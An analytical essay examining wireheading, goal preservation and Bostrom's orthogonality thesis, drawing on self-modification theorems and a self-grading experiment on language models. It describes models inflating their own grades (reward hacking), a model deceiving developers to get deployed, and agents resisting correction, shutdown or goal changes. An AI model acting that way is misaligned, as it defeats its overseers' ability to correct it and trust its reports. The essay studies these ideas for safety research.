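Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. Yampolskiy denies this when he argues from error rates and unlabelled pills. The theorem therefore counters the claim that a capable agent would choose to wirehead, provided its goal concerns something other than the signal, but it cannot show that the agent won't damage its goals by mistake. Everitt and colleagues call it an important next step to replace the assumption that the agent knows these effects with a general ability to learn about self-modification.

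They also assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This leaves out a rival who can read the agent's code and offers the agent something in return for changing its goals.

The result is less surprising than one about all intelligent agents would be. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. The theorem is mainly useful for identifying what a designer must get right. The agent has to predict how a modification would change its behaviour and judge the resulting future by its present goals. The hedonistic and ignorant agents show what can happen when one of these two abilities is missing.

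Stability also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even when the agent needs to explore to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong.

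### What training produces

In training, a developer chooses a reward and a learning rule but can't directly choose a row from the table. The developer then has to work out from the system's behaviour what it is trying to do, if it has a stable goal at all.

Theorem 16 gives little guidance here, because it covers only modifications that the agent chooses as actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms don't modify themselves in this sense, because their rule for turning experience into behaviour stays fixed even as their behaviour changes. When a developer's algorithm adjusts a language model after each answer, the model may never have the chance to accept or refuse the adjustment.

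Africa and Ting's experiment, in which two language models graded their own answers, shows what such adjustments can do. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have roughly seven to eight billion parameters, classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. In the "selfgrade" condition, the reward was the model's own grade. In the "honest" condition, the model still graded itself, but the reward was accuracy. In a control condition, the reward was also accuracy, and the model did not grade itself. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

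Because the honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, Africa and Ting attribute the difference in their results to the link between grade and reward. For summaries, the link accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 by which grades exceeded accuracy. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, lower than the accuracy of about 0.20 in the control condition, where the model could not set its own reward.

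The other 0.55 appeared even when accuracy set the reward, but some of it may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They used ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. In the honest condition, there was almost no inflation on arithmetic or film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20 even in the selfgrade condition. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make a guaranteed high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation may be that a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly cannot overstate its accuracy by more than 0.2.

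Grade inflation doesn't show that the models chose to wirehead. Africa and Ting used a training method called REINFORCE, which compares the reward for each answer with a running average. If the reward is above average, the algorithm makes the words the model has just produced more likely in future, and if it is below, less likely. A model that happens to give itself a high grade therefore becomes more likely to do so again, whatever led to the grade. The method doesn't require the model to know that a reward exists, let alone to compare futures with and without tampering.

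A hedonistic or realistic agent, by contrast, makes that comparison before it acts. Training could in principle produce such an agent, and its goal might be reward, accuracy or something else that correlated with reward during training. Inflated grades could come from a goal of maximising reward or from a habit that serves no goal.

Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also suggest that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even when they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deployed it. That would be deliberate deception rather than wireheading, because the model would be using its grades only to influence what people did, in pursuit of a goal in the world.

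To find out what kind of agent a trained model is, an experimenter would need to offer it choices that would lead different kinds of agents to act differently, and check that it understood them. Suppose a model trained to play chess could either fix its reward at the maximum or replace its goal with one that is always satisfied. A hedonistic agent would accept the new goal. A realistic agent that cared about reward would refuse it but fix the reward, and a realistic agent that cared about winning would do neither unless doing so helped it win. A model that had picked up a habit might do whatever most resembled the actions that training had rewarded.

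## If capable agents did wirehead, would Bostrom's claims be false?

Suppose nearly every machine above some level of intelligence ended up wireheading once it could alter itself. This would be strong evidence against goal-content integrity if the machines did it by choice, but much weaker evidence if they did it by mistake. The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom words it, would probably still hold in either case.

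### Having a reason, acting on it and succeeding

A chess machine can have a reason to keep its goal of winning but not act on that reason. It can also act on the reason and fail, for instance by botching a repair to its own code. If engineers found that the machine no longer had this goal, they couldn't tell from this alone which had happened.

Bostrom argues that agents have a reason to preserve their goals, and predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to act on it. He doesn't predict that they will all succeed. Yampolskiy's points about error rates and unlabelled pills therefore don't refute Bostrom's claims, because they concern mistakes, and an agent that changes its goals by mistake may still have had a reason to preserve them.

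Wireheading by choice could prove Bostrom wrong in predicting that capable agents will keep their goals. He expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons, so his prediction should become more reliable as machines improve. It would be wrong if machines with goals about the world instead became more likely to abandon those goals deliberately as they grew more capable. They might still have a reason to keep their goals, as a smoker has a reason to quit, but a reason they regularly ignored would not help Bostrom forecast what they will do.

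Even without wireheading, an agent may have a reason to preserve a goal and not act on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), discussing the parallel argument that agents will try to stay in existence, points out that what helps with one goal need not help with all of an agent's final goals taken together. The same is true of preserving goals. A machine that wanted both to win at chess and to please its owners might give up its goal of winning at chess if its owners came to hate the game.

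Researchers disagree about how strong the tendency is. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected intrinsic desires, and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom conjectured, though a bias is weaker than a near-universal rule. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity by seeking power.

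### Is wireheading a fifth exception?

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might intentionally change its final goals. One is social signalling. An agent whose goals others can see might miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it, so it makes keeping its word a final goal and lets others verify the change. Another is social preferences, when others care what the agent's goals are and the agent wants to please or frustrate them. An agent may also have preferences about its own goals, such as a final goal of becoming compassionate. Finally, an agent might change its goals to save memory. If a chess machine's utility function included a long section on a variant it would almost certainly never play, the machine might delete that section.

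In all four cases, the change serves the goals the agent had before making it. Wireheading isn't a fifth case, because replacing its utility function with a constant 1 doesn't help the chess machine win more games. Some instances of wireheading might still fall under the existing four. A machine whose final goal is to have satisfied goals would be acting on a preference about its own goals if it wireheaded. A machine that had finished the only match it cared about could delete its whole utility function to save space.

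Bostrom adds that people often willingly let their values change. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't yet care about it or even like children. He suggests that such a person may already value becoming someone who loves their child, or may want the experience of being a parent, which involves that change. This helps reconcile human goal change with his argument, but it also shows how easy it is to find an earlier goal that explains a change after the fact.

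The same difficulty affects the explanation of wireheading in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine an AGI that seems to pursue a goal X and has a memory unit, the "utilometer", that measures its progress. The AGI discovers that it can raise the utilometer's reading directly. They conclude that people had been wrong about its final goal, which had always been to maximise the reading. This may often be correct. But if people explain every case of wireheading this way, no behaviour could count as evidence against goal-content integrity.

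Testing the explanation that the chess machine cared only about its counter requires evidence from before it could wirehead. For example, engineers could offer the machine an upgrade that would help it win more games but make its counter report fewer wins. A machine that wanted a high count would refuse. If the machine understood the offer, accepted it, and later abandoned chess to raise the counter, it would be hard to argue that it had cared only about the counter.

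### Wireheads that guard their reward

A wireheaded machine could still be dangerous. Yampolskiy describes machines that seize resources and kill people to protect the channel that supplies their reward.

Whether a wirehead behaves like this depends on what it values afterwards. Suppose its new utility function gives 1 to every possible future, including those in which someone switches it off or restores its old goal. If it judges the future by that function, it has no reason to prevent either. But if the function gives 1 only for each step at which the machine is running, the machine has a strong reason to resist being switched off. With a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth 10, while running for five steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.1. Everitt and colleagues call a machine a "survival agent" if its remaining goal is to continue existing.

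A machine that tampers with its reward signal has reason to protect its power supply, its altered sensor and its desire for reward. Even with the maximum reward, it might try to make the supply more secure. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Likewise, a wirehead that was 99% sure of keeping its reward could use more resources to become 99.9% sure.

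After the change, a machine can therefore again have Bostrom's reason to protect its goals, and can again be dangerous. Anyone who thinks that wireheading refutes goal-content integrity would have to explain why a machine readily gave up one goal and then fought to keep the next. The simplest explanation is that it had wanted reward from the start, in which case it never gave up its final goal.

### The timing problem

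Another objection to goal-content integrity doesn't involve wireheading and applies even if an agent perfectly foresees the effects of every change. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has the goal.

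They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to an end) from *ends-rationality* (choosing ends on the basis of reasons). For example, someone who values consistency for its own sake but decides on reflection that it doesn't matter has changed an end for a reason. Bostrom can't use ends-rationality to show that goals will stay fixed, because it could just as well lead an agent to change them. So the argument for preserving goals has to rest on means-rationality alone.

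In one example from the debate, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice from a friend. She didn't turn down any cake on Monday, while she still had the goal, and she no longer had that goal on Tuesday.

In another example, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button. She knows this, but she paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished. According to the timing argument, she was never means-irrational, because she took the means to her goal on the first day and no longer had the goal on the second.

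One critic replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this as the "delay objection". They accept that an agent normally shouldn't ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means it will lack is the goal itself. In their view, an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it won't have when the failure happens.

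The critic answers that an agent is means-irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not the goal is eventually achieved. This seems right. If Marian threw away all her paint while still wanting a blue wall, she would be acting irrationally even if a neighbour then happened to paint it for her. If she did everything sensible and rain ruined the wall, she would have failed without being irrational. The exception for goals is also hard to justify in a machine. A chess machine's future wins depend on both its processor and its goal of winning, so if it has a reason to stop someone removing the processor, it has the same sort of reason to stop someone removing the goal.

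The timing argument works better for goals with a built-in condition. Perhaps Ronya wants to eat cake only while she likes cake. If she counts every cake she will refuse, keeping the goal leads to no refusals and dropping it leads to one. If she counts only the refusals she makes while she has the goal, both choices lead to none, and she has no reason to prefer either. Many human goals have such a condition, such as wanting to go dancing on Saturday if you still feel like it.

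An agent with only conditional goals would have no instrumental reason to protect them, so they might be quite unstable. If it had ten opportunities to drop a goal and tossed a coin each time, it would have about one chance in a thousand of keeping the goal. Bostrom's argument assumes that agents care about the outcome even in futures where they have stopped caring. This is a substantive assumption about what an agent wants, and it does not follow from the agent being good at choosing means. The realistic agents in the 2016 theorems satisfy it because they score all later steps with their present utility function.

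The timing argument also casts doubt on Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi and the pill. Gandhi may refuse to become a killer because he believes killing is wrong, but Southan and colleagues point out that a thesis about all superintelligent agents can't assume that they have moral beliefs. A human may also keep a goal because losing it would make their life worse, while a machine might not have any well-being. Their conclusion is compatible with machines preserving their goals for other reasons, such as human-like attachments learned in training.

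They argue that instrumental rationality permits an agent to drop its goal. They don't predict that agents will do so, or claim that an agent changing its goal will choose one that is easy to satisfy. Yampolskiy, by contrast, tries to explain why machines might wirehead, and his explanation would need to work even if wireheading were irrational.

The timing argument is also about rational coherence, whereas Bostrom's claim is about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* notes that what someone has reason to do can differ from what it would be rationally coherent for them to do. Even if an agent could change its goals without incoherence, it might still have a reason to keep them, and an agent choosing whatever best served its present goal might still act on that reason.

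Philosophers and AI researchers have started to take account of such criticism. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites Southan and colleagues among those who push back against instrumental convergence. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), recent critiques, including one about timing, leave the safety concern in place but change what experiments have to show. The paper examines the language model OLMo-3 at different stages of training and scores its answers from 0 to 1 for signs of convergent behaviour, with 0.5 as the threshold. It cautions that behaviour on such a test doesn't establish that a model has a corresponding internal goal.

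### Can such an agent exist, and can it last?

The orthogonality thesis says only that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is possible. People can easily mistake it for the stronger claim that such an agent would keep its goal, or for the claim that someone is likely to build one. Widespread wireheading would affect these three claims differently.

Suppose a highly intelligent machine wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. After an hour, it discovers how to edit its utility function and makes it always return 1. For that hour, it combined great intelligence with a bizarre goal, which is all that Bostrom's wording requires. He doesn't assume that the combination must last. He allows for "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves, and gives the example of an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

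Wireheading would refute the claim that such agents can exist only if it prevented every possible machine from ever being highly intelligent while still caring about pi. This would have to include machines that could not alter their own goals and machines that were highly intelligent from the start. Yampolskiy's arguments don't come close to showing this. The 2016 theorems also provide a counterexample in an idealised setting, since a realistic agent can choose perfectly and still keep its original utility function.

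The claim that such agents can last is much more vulnerable. If all self-modifying machines wireheaded soon after reaching a certain level of intelligence, none above that level would keep calculating pi for long. Bostrom acknowledges instability as a problem for some unusual goals, but here it would affect almost every goal. The orthogonality thesis would still be literally true, but much less useful as a warning. Bostrom uses it to argue that people can't assume a superintelligence will share human values, and that it might care only about calculating pi. If such machines always became wireheads soon afterward, people would have more reason to worry about wireheads than about machines that calculate pi.

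How likely anyone is to build a lasting pi-calculator is a separate question. Bostrom thinks it would probably be technically easier to give a superintelligence the goal of calculating pi than a complex goal such as human welfare. If all capable agents wireheaded, that comparison would be undermined in practice, because neither goal would survive. The question of which final goals are possible would remain open.

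### Changing goals to make a bargain

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes a different way that intelligence might change an agent's goals. Miller and his co-authors distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version says that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in any environment. The weak version says only that almost any such pair is compatible in at least some environments. They present counterexamples to the strong version that are consistent with the weak one.

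Their examples come from game theory. An AGI that wants paperclips promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 paperclips to the AGI, the reward takes 3 to provide, and the AGI gets nothing if she is mean. Once she has been nice, the AGI would do better to break its promise and keep all 10. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AGI gets nothing. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as losing 5 paperclips, breaking the promise is worth only 5 to it, while keeping it is worth 7. Alice can then trust the AGI, which ends up with 7 paperclips, so the change serves its original goal.

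Such a change normally makes sense only if the AGI expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how other agents will treat it, and can let them at least partly observe the new function. An agent far more powerful than all the others has little need to bargain, so the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes. If many evenly matched AGIs are struggling to survive, each may have to devote almost all of its utility function to influencing the others, and their utility functions may become nearly identical. They could avoid this by agreeing to limit the changes, but each would be tempted to cheat.

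A series of such bargains can defeat an agent's original goal even though the agent judges each change by the goals it has at the time. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser ally and agree to value both products equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They accept because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. To prevent this, it should have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original utility function, though this might have made it a less trustworthy ally.

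Miller and his co-authors say that most of their examples could count against either goal-content integrity or orthogonality. They choose orthogonality because whether the AGI changes its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is. But Bostrom's wording fits the weak version of orthogonality better, and he had already listed social signalling as one reason for an agent to change its goals. The examples seem more important as limits on goal-content integrity, especially where competition is intense.

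Wireheading could occur even where bargaining couldn't. A machine alone in the universe would have nobody to influence by changing its utility function, but it could still set its own reward to the maximum. If capable agents wireheaded in every environment, even the weak version would fail, provided that "compatible" means that an agent can keep the goal. The weak version could still hold if "compatible" means only that the agent can have the goal for a time.

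### Predicting what a machine will want

Stable goals matter most where Bostrom discusses how to predict a superintelligence's behavior. One of his methods is "predictability through design competence". If the designers can make a machine stably pursue the goal they choose, anyone who knows that goal can partly predict what the machine will do. Universal wireheading would make this method useless for any machine able to alter itself, however well its designers had specified the goal.

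Wireheading would also weaken another method, prediction from inheritance. A machine copied from a human brain might keep some of that person's motives, but it could lose them by wireheading. Bostrom already warns that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

Bostrom's remaining method, prediction from convergent instrumental reasons, might still work. We can use it without knowing a machine's final goal, as long as we know that the goal is one of the many that staying in existence and acquiring resources would serve. One such goal is to receive the maximum reward for as long as possible. An engineer who tried to build a chess player and got a wirehead with this goal could still expect it to protect its power supply, though not to play chess.
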